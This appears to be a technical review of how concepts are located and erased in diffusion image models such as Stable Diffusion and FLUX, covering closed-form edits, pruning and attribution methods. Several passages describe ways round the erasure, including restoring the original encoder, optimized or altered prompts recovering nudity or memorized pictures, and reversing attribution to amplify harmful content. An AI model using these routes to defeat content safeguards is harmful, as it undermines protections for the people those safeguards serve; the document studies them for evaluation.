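For Stable Diffusion XL, the best match is *InstantStyle* (Wang et al., 2024), which uses pictures as prompts. It transfers the style of a reference picture with IP-Adapter, an add-on that feeds image features into the U-Net through extra cross-attention layers. Wang et al. switched off the add-on except in the blocks they had identified with style. According to *One-Shot Learning for Pose-Guided Person Image Synthesis in the Wild* (2024), *InstantStyle* assigns style to `up_blocks.0.attentions.1` and spatial layout to `down_blocks.2.attentions.1`.

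These two groups also contain LocoGen's layers 45 and 15. Each group holds only ten of the 70 layers, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence, especially since one method gave the blocks text and the other gave them images. The agreement is more convincing for style, because the other match is between layout and objects, which are different attributes.

The style region may be wider than either result suggests. In the same study of person images, the neighbouring group `up_blocks.0.attentions.0` also contributed to style, and the researchers used both groups. The two groups cover layers 34 to 53, more than a quarter of the model's cross-attention layers.

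B-LoRA separates the content of a single picture from its style by training small add-on weights (LoRAs) in different blocks of Stable Diffusion XL. *Abstract-LoRA* (Hu, 2026) builds on this method. It reports that B-LoRA linked block B2 to content and block B3 to style, then uses prompt swapping to divide the content further. Changing "woman" to "man" in B2 alone changed the person but not the background. Changing "plain background" to "complex background" in B1 alone did the reverse. Each pair of prompts differs in a single word, so the test avoids the missing-house problem in LocoGen's style prompts.

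The blocks are less separate than those pictures suggest. When Hu kept the style weights in B3 and added weights carrying a content picture's background to B1, measured similarity to the reference style fell in all four test scenarios. *UnZipLoRA* (2024) calls B-LoRA's division too coarse and reports that B-LoRA fails to recover a subject's appearance without the style. Its own method divides the up blocks more finely and assigns part of them to the subject, whereas LocoGen's layer for objects is in the down blocks.

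The choice of denoising steps may matter as well as the choice of layers. *Disentangled Stylized Image Generation via IP-Cross-Attention Rearrangement* (2026) fed a style picture to different blocks at different stages of denoising. Feeding it to the deep blocks overrode the content of the text prompt, while feeding it to the shallow blocks produced images that followed the prompt but looked much less like the reference style. The best compromise was to use the intermediate and shallow blocks during the intermediate steps. LocoGen can't find such a combination of layers and steps because it searches only over layers.

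In a diffusion transformer such as FLUX, the swap takes more work because the text vectors change from block to block. In *SplitFlux*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore ran two prompts separately, saved the text vectors from every block, and inserted the second prompt's vectors into selected blocks of a third run. They tested objects and "style" on 100 pictures each. For style, they changed only colour words, as in "a photo of a red object", so their result provides little evidence about painters' styles.

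Swapping the text in the first 19 of FLUX's 57 blocks changed neither the object nor the colour. Swapping it in blocks 20 to 29 changed the object in every picture but never the colour, and swapping it in blocks 30 to 57 changed the colour in 95% of the pictures but never the object. The boundary was less sharp when Yang and colleagues trained LoRAs on single pictures. Adding the weights from blocks 30, 31 and 32 to those from the content blocks preserved the subject better but brought in more of the picture's style. The range they assign to style contains 28 blocks, almost half the network, so it narrows the choice of where to edit much less than LocoGen's small windows do.

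## Solving for new weights at the located layers

Basu and colleagues developed two weight edits to erase concepts permanently, one for each of their localization methods. DiffQuickFix (2023) changes one matrix in the first self-attention layer of the text encoder, where causal tracing had found the only causal state. LocoEdit (2024) changes the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers that prompt swapping identifies. Both edits solve the same least-squares problem.

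An experimenter can solve for the new weights directly only if the layer's output can be written as a matrix times a vector, with no nonlinear step. Basu and colleagues give this as a reason for not editing the U-Net's causal layers, which contain nonlinear steps.

### The equation behind DiffQuickFix

DiffQuickFix changes only the output matrix, one of four weight matrices in the text encoder's first self-attention layer. The other three compute the queries, keys and values for the attention step, and the output matrix transforms the result of that step into the layer's output.

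The experimenter writes pairs of captions. The first caption in a pair names the unwanted concept, such as "Van Gogh", and the second names a replacement, such as "painting". For pair $i$, $k_i$ is the vector that enters the output matrix at the last token of the subject in the first caption. The vector $v_i$ is what the original matrix, $W'$, produces for the second caption. (The letters stand for "key" and "value", but these are not the keys and values of attention. Here a key is an input to the matrix, and a value is the output it should lead to.)

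The new matrix $W$ is the one that minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|W k_i - v_i\|^2 + \lambda\,\|W - W'\|^2$$

The first term is small when $W$ maps "Van Gogh" to "painting". The second is small when $W$ stays close to the original weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. This is ridge regression, except that it pulls the weights towards their original values instead of towards zero.

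At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $W$ is zero:

$$\sum_i (W k_i - v_i)\,k_i^T + \lambda\,(W - W') = 0$$

Moving everything that contains $W$ to one side gives

$$W\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i k_i k_i^T\Big) = \lambda W' + \sum_i v_i k_i^T$$

The matrix in brackets always has an inverse if $\lambda$ is positive, so the solution is

$$W = \Big(\lambda W' + \sum_i v_i k_i^T\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i k_i k_i^T\Big)^{-1}$$

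Computing the new weights takes less than a second. Basu and colleagues report that this is about 1,000 times faster than the fine-tuning methods of the time, ESD and Concept Ablation.

With a single pair, the solution simplifies to a form that shows what happens to every other input:

$$W = W' + \frac{(v - W'k)\,k^T}{\lambda + k^T k}$$

The edit therefore shifts the layer's output for an input $x$ in the direction $v - W'k$, which leads from "Van Gogh" to "painting". The size of the shift is proportional to $k^T x$, the dot product of the key and $x$, so the output doesn't change if $x$ is orthogonal to the key.

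### A worked example

Suppose the vectors have only two dimensions and the original matrix is the identity, so that every input passes through unchanged. Let the unwanted concept be $k = (1, 0)$ and its replacement $v = (0, 1)$, with $\lambda = 0.1$. Then

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.09 & 0 \\ 0.91 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

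The concept now maps to about (0.09, 0.91), which is close to the replacement. The input (0, 1) is orthogonal to the concept and does not move. If the concept is Van Gogh, a related input could be another painter with similar brushwork. The related input (0.6, 0.8) moves to about (0.05, 1.35), so it loses nearly all of what it shared with the concept and becomes about a third longer.

A larger $\lambda$ protects the related input better but erases less. Another option is to add a pair that maps the related input to its own original output. UCE, the closed-form method that edits all cross-attention layers, protects its list of other concepts in this way. The last column shows what such a pair does here:

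| Input | $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 0.1$, related input protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept (1, 0) | (0.09, 0.91) | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.13, 0.87) |
| Orthogonal (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.56, 0.44) |
| Related (0.6, 0.8) | (0.05, 1.35) | (0.30, 1.10) | (0.53, 0.87) |

Protection keeps the output for the related input near its old value, but the output for the orthogonal input, which was safe before, now changes a lot. In two dimensions, a linear edit can't erase one input and keep two others. Real text vectors have hundreds of dimensions, so the conflict is much milder, but it grows with the number of concepts an editor erases or protects.

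DiffQuickFix has no protected pairs. To preserve other concepts, it relies only on $\lambda$ and the assumption that they overlap little with the erased one. This was enough in a small test. Basu and colleagues took ten concepts from the Concept Ablation study: five artists (Van Gogh, Monet, Salvador Dalí, Greg Rutkowski and Jeremy Mann) and five objects (cat, Grumpy Cat, Nemo, R2-D2 and Snoopy). They erased one at a time and generated pictures of the others. The CLIP scores of those pictures were essentially the same as before the edit, and a model with Van Gogh erased could still generate pictures in Monet's style.

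### Does the edit work only in the first layer?

Causal tracing had singled out the first self-attention layer, but because restoring a concept is a different task from erasing it, Basu and colleagues applied DiffQuickFix to each of the encoder's 12 self-attention layers in turn. They averaged the results over styles, objects and office-holders. The CLIP score between the pictures and the concept fell when they edited the first layer, layer 0, but stayed high when they edited any of layers 1 to 11. In the example pictures, R2-D2 became a generic robot only after the edit to layer 0, and edits to other layers produced pictures much like the original model's.

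This is direct evidence that localization can predict where an edit will work. Neither tracing nor prompt swapping provides that alone. But the evidence covers only one encoder and one kind of edit, and that kind of edit, like tracing, may favour early layers. For example, replacing what layer 5 adds with what it would add for "painting" does not remove what earlier layers have already added to the vectors for "Gogh" and the tokens after it.

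A different edit does work in later layers. In *ReFACT*, Arad, Orgad and Belinkov (2023) changed the second matrix of a feed-forward layer in the same text encoder, used in Stable Diffusion 1.4, to update what the model associates with a phrase. For example, they wanted "the Prince of Wales" to produce Prince William. DiffQuickFix also maps one phrase to another to erase a concept.

Their update for a single pair resembles the one above:

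$$W = W' + \frac{(v - W'k)\,(C^{-1}k)^T}{(C^{-1}k)^T k}$$

The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which directions the layer's inputs usually take. Multiplying the key by $C^{-1}$ turns the update away from these directions, so the layer's outputs for common inputs change less. This method has no $\lambda$, and the edited layer maps the key exactly to the new value.

The more important difference is how they choose $v$. DiffQuickFix uses the layer's output for the replacement caption as $v$. Arad and colleagues search for a vector that, when inserted at the chosen layer, brings the encoder's final output for "the Prince of Wales" close to its output for "Prince William" and keeps it away from its outputs for "Prince Charles" and unrelated texts. The search can therefore compensate for what the earlier layers have added, but it makes the edit slower, taking up to two minutes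 on one graphics card.

On a validation set, layer 7 worked best for people's roles and the appearance of things, and layer 9 for default attributes such as the colour of roses. Edits that gave people an emotional expression worked better in the lower layers. On a set of 100 role and appearance edits created for the study, the edited phrase produced the new subject in 93.4% of pictures, and 95.4% of the tests on unrelated prompts showed no unwanted change. Tracing had not marked any feed-forward layer as causal, so a layer can fail that test and still be a good place to edit.

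### What DiffQuickFix removes and what it misses

Adding more pairs to the sums erases several concepts in one step. When Basu and colleagues removed all ten of their test concepts together, the CLIP scores were similar to those after single edits. They also removed 50 artists at once, from a list of those Stable Diffusion imitates best. The CLIP score between the pictures and the artists' names fell from 0.29 to 0.21, so the names had lost much of their effect, but a damaged model would also score low.

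Editing by name can miss prompts that don't contain the name. After the Van Gogh edit, the prompt "Starry Night painting" still produced his picture. This is unsurprising given the equation, because the prompt shares no token with "Van Gogh" and the first layer has barely begun to combine words into meanings, so its input for "Starry Night" probably overlaps little with the key. Concept Ablation missed the same prompt, so the problem isn't specific to this layer. Basu and colleagues expect that adding a pair for "Starry Night" would work, but someone would have to think of every such title.

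The edit still worked when the prompt used the misspelling "van gog" or the description "Dutch artist with one ear". The second result may be weak evidence, since the original model may never have linked that description closely to Van Gogh.

In the other failure, Basu and colleagues replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, but prompts about the scenery of Paris still produced the Eiffel Tower. The word "Paris" was enough to make the U-Net draw it. They acknowledge that the concept stays in the U-Net and that an optimized prompt might recover it. Anyone with the weights could also bring the concept back by fine-tuning the text encoder or, more easily, by replacing the edited encoder with the original, which is public.

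In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) later tested DiffQuickFix independently on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 60 painting styles and 20 kinds of object. After a style edit, the erased style was absent from 96.4% of the pictures that should no longer show it, and a classifier still recognized other styles 93.9% of the time. For objects, the figures were 94.0% and 98.4%. UCE erased about as well, but the classifier then recognized other styles only 60.2% of the time and other objects only 39.4%. DiffQuickFix's result is good for editing one matrix, but the comparison with UCE doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of layers, because the two methods also edit different networks.

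Nudity was much harder to erase. On a set of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, DiffQuickFix reduced the share of pictures with nudity from 17.8% to 2.0%. But the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 0.315 to 0.289, and one automated attack still obtained nude pictures in 53.5% of cases, compared with 78.2% for the unedited model. Lee and colleagues suggest that nudity is more abstract than a style or an object because it often comes from a combination of posture and exposed skin. They also suggest that an early layer doesn't hold enough information to isolate it.

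Their own method, HiRM, still edits the located layer but sets the target at a later one. It trains the encoder's first block so that the output of the last block changes in the desired way. The better of its two versions reduced nudity to 0.7%, with a CLIP score of 0.306. HiRM also trains the whole first block instead of solving for one matrix, so it differs from DiffQuickFix in more than the target. In a further test, however, Lee and colleagues trained the same block every time and varied only the layer that supplied the target. Targets in early layers erased more but damaged other concepts badly, and targets near the end gave a better balance. As with *ReFACT*, how well an edit works depends on the chosen target as well as on which layer is edited.

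### LocoEdit

LocoEdit applies the same least-squares idea to the U-Net. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, it edits two neighbouring cross-attention layers out of 16. In Stable Diffusion XL, it edits three out of 70 for style and five for objects. It solves separately for each layer's key matrix and value matrix.

The experimenter again writes pairs of captions, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh" and "a house in the style of a painting". The text encoder's final vectors for the last subject token become the rows of two matrices, $X_{\text{orig}}$ for the original captions and $X_{\text{target}}$ for the replacements. If $\hat{W}$ is the old key or value matrix, the new one minimizes

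$$\|X_{\text{orig}} W - X_{\text{target}} \hat{W}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|W - \hat{W}\|^2$$

The printed solution in the paper is hard to follow. It uses a matrix $Y_{\text{target}}$ that the text never defines, after defining a $Y_{\text{orig}}$ that it doesn't use, and it writes the same constant as $\lambda_1$ in one place and $\lambda_K$ in another. Setting the derivative to zero shows that $Y_{\text{target}}$ must be $X_{\text{target}}\hat{W}$, the old layer's output for the replacement captions, and that there is only one constant for each matrix:

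$$W = (X_{\text{orig}}^T X_{\text{orig}} + \lambda I)^{-1}(X_{\text{orig}}^T X_{\text{target}} \hat{W} + \lambda \hat{W})$$

This is the DiffQuickFix formula with rows and columns exchanged. Basu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01 for keys and values in every model.

Both terms in the second bracket end in $\hat{W}$, so the solution also has the form

$$W = M\hat{W}, \qquad M = (X_{\text{orig}}^T X_{\text{orig}} + \lambda I)^{-1}(X_{\text{orig}}^T X_{\text{target}} + \lambda I)$$

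The matrix $M$ depends only on the captions and $\lambda$, so it is the same for the keys and values of every layer. An edited layer computes the same keys and values from a prompt vector $x$ as the old layer would have computed from $xM$. LocoEdit is therefore a permanent version of prompt swapping in which the located layers receive a rewritten prompt and the others receive the original. Applying it to every cross-attention layer would have the same effect as multiplying the text encoder's output by $M$.

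The edit imitates a prompt swap imperfectly because LocoEdit fits $M$ only to the last subject token, whereas a swap gives the located layers new vectors for every token. The outputs for the other tokens change only to the extent that their vectors overlap with that token's vector.

The swap itself also rarely removes a style completely. Human raters gave it the top rating, for complete removal, in 13.9% of cases. The top rating was more common for objects (39.4%), where it meant that a different object had replaced the original, and for office-holders (59.2%), where it meant that a different person had. An edit that imitates the swap at the same layers would probably also leave traces of a style.

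### How LocoEdit compares with earlier methods

LocoEdit lowered the CLIP scores for styles and objects in Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL and in Openjourney. The drop for style was larger in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Openjourney than in 2.1 and XL. The method worked in Stable Diffusion XL even though tracing had found no single causal state in that model's text encoders. LocoEdit doesn't need one because it changes how the U-Net uses the finished prompt vectors.

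Basu and colleagues compared LocoEdit with DiffQuickFix, ESD and Concept Ablation on Stable Diffusion 1.5. It was about as good as the others on styles and slightly worse on objects. On facts about office-holders it did better than DiffQuickFix, the only other method of the four that makes such edits. The researchers attribute the weaker result on objects to LocoEdit changing some of an object's characteristics rather than the whole object, which they say is enough to remove trademarked features. This explanation is reasonable for Snoopy, since a generic beagle infringes no trademark, but not when the aim is to remove a whole category such as cats.

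For retention, they generated pictures from 320 ordinary prompts, combining 80 objects with four locations, and measured the CLIP score before and after an edit:

| Model | After a style edit | After an object edit |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 30.04 | 30.04 |
| DiffQuickFix | 29.61 | 29.32 |
| LocoEdit | 29.99 | 29.40 |

LocoEdit does almost no measurable damage after a style edit. After an object edit, its advantage over DiffQuickFix is 0.08 points, too small to mean much. The prompts are an easy test because they mention no painters, and the worked example suggests that an edit to Van Gogh's style would do most of its damage to the styles of similar artists.

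None of these comparisons shows whether editing only the located layers helps, because the methods differ in much more than which layers they edit. Basu and colleagues say that localized editing is better than updating all layers of the U-Net, but their evidence is a single figure of example pictures. For some prompts about objects and office-holders, editing the located layers gave correct pictures where editing all layers gave wrong ones. The figure has no scores and doesn't cover style, and a fair comparison would also need to match the strength of the two edits.

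The formula may explain the difference. Editing two of 16 layers leaves the other 14 reading the original prompt, so they can keep the rest of the picture intact. If all 16 read the rewritten prompt, no layer can correct an error in $M$. This would also explain why LocoEdit leaves some of an object behind, because the 14 unedited layers still read the object's name.

### Why the edit fails on DeepFloyd

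Prompt swapping found controlling layers in DeepFloyd, but when Basu and colleagues applied LocoEdit to those layers, the edited model produced incoherent images.

They suspect the text encoder is the cause. DeepFloyd uses T5, which lets each token attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, unlike CLIP. For the caption "a house in the style of Van Gogh", attention maps from T5's last layer show earlier words attending strongly to later ones. Even the vector for "house" can therefore carry some of Van Gogh's style, and an edit that maps only "Gogh" to "painting" misses it. The swap succeeded at the same layers because it replaced the vectors of all the tokens.

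The researchers offer this only as a hypothesis, and it explains why the style might survive the edit better than why the pictures degrade. Mapping every token to a replacement might cover the whole style, but they expect it could also destroy much of the model's other information.

FLUX, which reads its prompts through both CLIP and T5, poses a similar problem for DiffQuickFix. When Lee and colleagues used it to edit FLUX's CLIP encoder, the share of pictures with nudity fell from 88.4% to 57.9% on one set of adversarial prompts, but only from 4.49% to 4.44% on the ordinary set of risky prompts. The T5 encoder still passed on the full prompt, but that can't fully explain the results, because one version of HiRM, which also changes only the CLIP encoder, reduced the same two figures to 37.9% and 3.23%.

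## Switching parts of the model off

DiffQuickFix and LocoEdit both depend on an earlier experiment to locate the layers they edit. Switching off part of a model combines locating and editing in one step. If setting some weights to zero removes Van Gogh's style from the pictures, the model needed those weights to produce the style, and setting them to zero has already made the edit.

This approach also works on much smaller parts than layers. A weight is a single entry in a matrix, and a neuron is a single number in the vector that a layer computes. Researchers have erased styles and objects by switching off weights or neurons. Others have done the same to stop models from copying memorized training pictures, which has led to a dispute over whether a few neurons or weights can contain such a picture.

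### Dropping neurons in the located layers

Basu and colleagues tried switching off neurons in the layers that LocoGen had located for style in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The key and value matrices in these layers turn each prompt vector into 1,280 numbers, which the researchers treated as neurons. To find the neurons for Van Gogh, they ran prompts with and without his name and computed a z-score for how strongly each neuron's activations differed between the two groups. They then set the neurons with the largest differences to zero during image generation.

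The researchers tested the styles of six painters, switching off 30, 50 or 100 neurons at a time. Switching off more neurons removed more of the style but also lowered the quality of the pictures. The researchers suggest that some of these neurons also carry information about other visual attributes. One hundred neurons are about 8% of the 1,280, so a style may depend on a small part of a located layer.

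The evidence is limited, though. Basu and colleagues tested the result on some of the same prompts they used to choose the neurons. They also don't report what happens when they switch off 100 random neurons in the same layers, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from choosing the right neurons.

### ConceptPrune

Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024), in *ConceptPrune*, looked in the feed-forward layers instead. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 of these in its U-Net. Each computes a vector of hidden activations, then multiplies it by a second matrix, $W$, to produce its output. ConceptPrune permanently sets some entries of $W$ to zero.

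To choose them, the experimenter writes target prompts such as "a cat in Van Gogh style" and reference prompts such as "a cat", and runs both from the same starting noise. Each weight then receives a score taken from Wanda, a method for shrinking language models:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\|h_j\|$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight that connects hidden neuron $j$ to output $i$, and $\|h_j\|$ measures how active that neuron is over all the prompts in a set. Wanda normally removes the weights with the lowest scores because the model can do without them. ConceptPrune removes a weight if its score on the target prompts is among the top few percent in its row and higher than its score on the reference prompts.

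The experimenter repeats this at each of the first denoising steps and combines the selections. The first ten of the 50 steps were enough for most concepts, so Chavhan and colleagues suggest that styles and objects take shape early in denoising. In total, the method removes about 0.12% of the model's weights.

The formula has a weakness that is easy to miss. Because $|W_{ij}|$ is the same for both sets of prompts, the second condition only checks whether hidden neuron $j$ is more active on the target prompts. It doesn't check by how much. Suppose a row has three weights and the method may remove only the one with the highest target score:

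| Hidden neuron | Size of weight | Activity, target | Activity, reference | Target score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 12 | 2 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 11 | 12 | 8.8 |

Neuron 2 is six times as active when the prompt mentions Van Gogh, but the method removes the weight from neuron 1, which barely responds to his name. The method is more likely to remove large weights, whatever the concept.

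The score also ignores the sign of a weight's effect. A very active weight could be making the picture look less like a Van Gogh, and removing it would then strengthen his style.

### A score for every weight

Component attribution does take the sign into account. In *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024) introduced a method called CAD to predict how switching off any given set of a model's components would affect a concept. In principle, a component can be a layer or a larger module, but they worked with single weights.

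The first thing they needed was a number, $J$, for how strongly the model responds to the concept. For erasure, they used the difference between the noise the model predicts with and without the concept's name in the prompt:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon(z_t, t) - \epsilon(z_t, c, t)\|^2$$

$J$ is the squared size of the bracketed term in the guidance formula, averaged over noisy latents and steps. If $J$ is zero, the word "parachute" has no effect on the picture.

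They then assumed that each weight contributes a fixed amount to $J$, so that the effect of removing several weights is the sum of their separate effects. One way to estimate these amounts is to switch off many random sets of weights and fit a linear regression. Nguyen and colleagues point out that earlier work on image classifiers used 100,000 such trials to explain one prediction. Diffusion models take many steps to produce each picture, so this approach would be far too slow.

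They used a first-order Taylor approximation instead. If $S$ is the set of weights to remove and $\tilde{w}$ denotes the model's weights after their removal, then

$$J(w) - J(\tilde{w}) \approx \sum_{i \in S} w_i\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}$$

Each weight's score is therefore its value multiplied by the slope of $J$ at that value. For instance, a weight of 0.5 with a slope of 0.2 has a score of 0.1, so removing it should lower $J$ by about 0.1. A weight of −0.3 with the same slope has a score of −0.06, so removing it should raise $J$ by about 0.06. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the scores of all the weights.

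The approximation assumes that the slope is constant between the weight's current value and zero, and that removing one weight doesn't change the effect of removing another. To check it, Nguyen and colleagues switched off small random sets of weights in Stable Diffusion 1.4 a thousand times. They report that the actual change in $J$ correlated well with the prediction.

However, the assumptions may hold less well for the weights that the edit removes, because these are the highest-scoring weights rather than a random set. A lower $J$ also doesn't guarantee that the parachute is gone from the picture. For both reasons, the erasure results matter more than the correlation.

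### What removing the highest-scoring weights erases

CAD-Erase sets the weights with the highest positive scores to zero. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on the ten object classes used to test ESD, removing 0.1% of the components for each class. They generated 500 pictures per class and ran an image classifier on them. For comparison, they ran ConceptPrune, ESD, UCE and RECE, which extends UCE with further edits to cross-attention. The averages over the ten classes are:

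| Method | Accuracy on the erased class | Accuracy on the other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| ConceptPrune | 13.3% | 66.0% |
| ESD | 0.7% | 51.2% |
| UCE | 3.3% | 78.9% |
| RECE | 0.1% | 77.8% |
| CAD-Erase | 1.8% | 71.2% |

CAD-Erase removed the objects almost completely and did better than ConceptPrune in both columns. UCE edits every cross-attention layer for every concept. It erased nearly as well as CAD-Erase and damaged the other classes less, but it left about 15% of churches and garbage trucks recognizable, while CAD-Erase left less than 4% of either.

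Settings affect these numbers a lot. ESD erased less and damaged the other classes less in its developers' own test of this kind. ConceptPrune may also have been at a disadvantage, because Nguyen and colleagues had to choose a value for a setting its paper doesn't specify and ran the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 instead of 1.5.

To erase nudity, they used the prompt "naked" to remove 0.075% of the components, then generated pictures from 4,702 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. A detector counted exposed body parts, including feet and armpits. The count fell from 798 to 43, compared with 62 for ConceptPrune, 88 for ESD, 98 for RECE and 229 for UCE. The CLIP score on ordinary captions hardly changed (31.32 before the edit, 31.30 after). Detections of female breasts fell from 271 to 6, but detections of male genitalia fell only from 18 to 13.

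Styles were harder to separate from each other. The researchers used LPIPS to measure how much the pictures changed, with 20 prompts for each of five painters. Averaged over the five edits, pictures in the erased style changed by 0.245 and pictures in other styles by 0.112. The side effects were largest when they erased Rembrandt or Caravaggio, who painted in similar ways. These figures don't show whether the erased style was gone.

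Results on newer models were mixed. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, average accuracy on the erased objects fell from 81% to 6% and accuracy on the other classes stayed at 79%, but churches were still recognizable in 38% of the pictures. The count of exposed body parts fell only from 761 to 277, while RECE reduced it to 18. In Stable Diffusion XL, removing at most 0.03% of the weights reduced the count from 748 to 95 without changing the CLIP score. With the same limit in Stable Diffusion 3.5, a diffusion transformer, the count fell from 514 to 157 and the CLIP score fell from 32.08 to 30.63.

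Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a model's knowledge of a concept is localized in a small number of weights. Stable Diffusion XL is an interesting case because causal tracing had failed to localize concepts there. A concept may depend on a few weights even if they are spread over many layers.

### Which layers contain the weights?

CAD-Erase can't pick out a few layers, because it sets a quota for every row of each matrix it prunes. It therefore removes weights from every target layer that has weights with positive scores. ConceptPrune works in a similar way. "Localized" thus has a different meaning here than for LocoGen, which looks for a small group of neighbouring layers.

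Nguyen and colleagues did compare types of layer, however. They applied CAD-Erase to one type at a time in Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Layers pruned | Accuracy on the erased class | Accuracy on the other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 1.8% | 71.2% |
| Self-attention | 5.3% | 58.0% |
| Cross-attention | 25.4% | 42.3% |
| Residual | 19.0% | 20.9% |

The feed-forward results are identical to those in the main comparison, so the object edits evidently changed only these layers. Pruning any other type of layer erased less on average and did more damage. The researchers infer that weights outside the feed-forward layers are highly entangled, with the same weights used for many concepts.

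In causal tracing, restoring a residual layer was enough to bring objects back, but pruning residual layers damaged nearly all the classes. So a layer can carry the information about an object without having weights used only for that object.

Editing cross-attention can still work despite this poor result. UCE edits the same layers of the same model and has the best retention of the methods in the comparison. Pruning does worse because it deletes weights that the model also uses for other words, while UCE redirects a single name. A test that switches weights off can therefore reject a layer where a closed-form edit works well.

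### Weights that suppress a concept

Some weights have negative scores, which suggests that they suppress a concept. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with CAD-Amplify, which removes the weights with the lowest scores. For this test, they redefined $J$ as the model's ability to predict the noise added to real pictures of the concept. They used only five pictures per class.

They chose classes that Stable Diffusion 1.4 often draws badly. After the edit, the classifier recognized cassette players in 27.6% of the pictures, up from 7.2%, chain saws in 98.2%, up from 69.0%, and churches in 93.8%, up from 76.2%. Accuracy on the other classes fell by less than five points in each case. When they applied the method to nudity, the count of exposed body parts rose from 798 to 991. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, it rose only from 761 to 786.

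These results show that removing weights can strengthen a concept, which restoring activations or swapping prompts could not have revealed. But "suppress" may overstate what these weights do. A negative score means that moving the weight towards zero should make the model better at predicting the five pictures. Removing many such weights at once therefore resembles a step of training on those pictures, and almost any model can improve on a class it draws badly. The researchers also chose pictures that the classifier already recognized and used the same kind of classifier to judge the result, which may have exaggerated the gains.

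Another experiment gives better support. If these weights suppress a concept, increasing them should erase it. Doubling them reduced average accuracy on the target class from 78.2% to 3.5% and left the other classes at 70.6%, almost the same result as removing the positive weights. But multiplying them by 1.5 had no effect on average, and multiplying them by 3 cut accuracy on the other classes to 35.8%. A linear score doesn't predict the sudden change between 1.5 and 2, although a classifier's accuracy need not change in proportion to $J$.

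For erasure, this means a located layer may contain weights with opposing effects, and an edit that weakens the whole layer would weaken both kinds. Nguyen and colleagues warn that anyone with access to the weights could also use the method in reverse to make a model produce more harmful content.

### Memorized pictures as a test of locality

It is hard to tell exactly when a style has disappeared. Memorized training pictures are easier to test because the output can be compared with the original. Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduces some of its training pictures almost exactly when given the right caption, whatever the starting noise. Researchers have published 500 such captions. Some produce an exact copy (verbatim memorization), while others produce the same composition with small variations, such as phone cases with different patterns (template memorization).

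Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, looked for the neurons responsible for memorization. They searched the value matrices of the seven cross-attention layers in the down and middle blocks, because switching off neurons in the up blocks barely affected memorization. For each caption, their method, NeMo, first collects neurons with unusually strong activations and switches them all off. It then switches layers and single neurons back on, and keeps only the neurons that the copying depends on.

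For verbatim memorization, a median of four neurons remained. One neuron was enough for 28 captions, and five or fewer were enough for two-thirds of all captions. Switching these neurons off reduced the similarity between the generated picture and the original from 0.83 to 0.09, where 1 is a perfect match. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers left it at 0.80. This comparison, which the neuron test on painters' styles lacked, shows that the choice of neurons matters.

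Most of the neurons were in the first cross-attention layers of the down blocks. Some were not specific to one picture. One responded to pictures of people and another to podcast covers, and together these two accounted for 17% of the verbatim captions.

In *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace*, Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) applied the Wanda score to the feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, separately for ten groups of ten memorized captions, with an empty prompt as the reference. For each group, the method selected fewer than 1% of the weights in these layers. The ten selections overlapped strongly, especially in the early down blocks and the up blocks. Removing the weights found with one group also reduced copying for captions outside that group.

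They concluded that memorization resides in a small and possibly unique part of the model, and found a similar overlap in Stable Diffusion 2.0. They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a dataset in which 100 pictures each appeared 50 times. An attack recovered eight of these pictures before pruning and none afterwards.

The ten selections could overlap even if the weights had nothing to do with memorization, because large weights score highly for any prompt and many hidden neurons are probably more active for any caption than for an empty one. Running the method on groups of ordinary captions would show how much overlap to expect. The drop in copying is better evidence that the removed weights matter, but it doesn't show that they contain the pictures.

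### The case against locality

Hintersdorf and colleagues had warned that the neurons they had identified might only trigger the copying, while other parts of the U-Net carry it out. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) later tested this idea in *Finding Dori*, and they argue that pruning hides memorized pictures without removing them from the model.

They pruned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with NeMo or with the feed-forward method, then gave it text vectors that differed from those of the original captions. A picture counted as memorized if at least one of ten attempts closely matched the original:

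| Pruning method | Copied with the original caption | Copied with other text vectors |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Feed-forward pruning | 0% | 72% |

The same treatment reproduced none of the pictures that the model had not memorized. This control matters because the text vectors could in principle hold enough information to describe a picture that the model doesn't know. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, the altered vectors brought back all the memorized pictures after pruning with NeMo and 53% of them after feed-forward pruning. Pruning 10% of the feed-forward weights instead of 1% did remove the pictures from version 1.4, but it made the model much worse at generating anything else.

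This shows that pruning doesn't reliably remove a picture. To test whether the picture had a fixed location, Kowalczuk and colleagues took 100 different text vectors that all made the unpruned model produce the same memorized picture. If it did, the activations should have been similar across the 100 runs. In the layers that the two methods examine, the activations differed about as much as they did between 100 captions for different memorized pictures.

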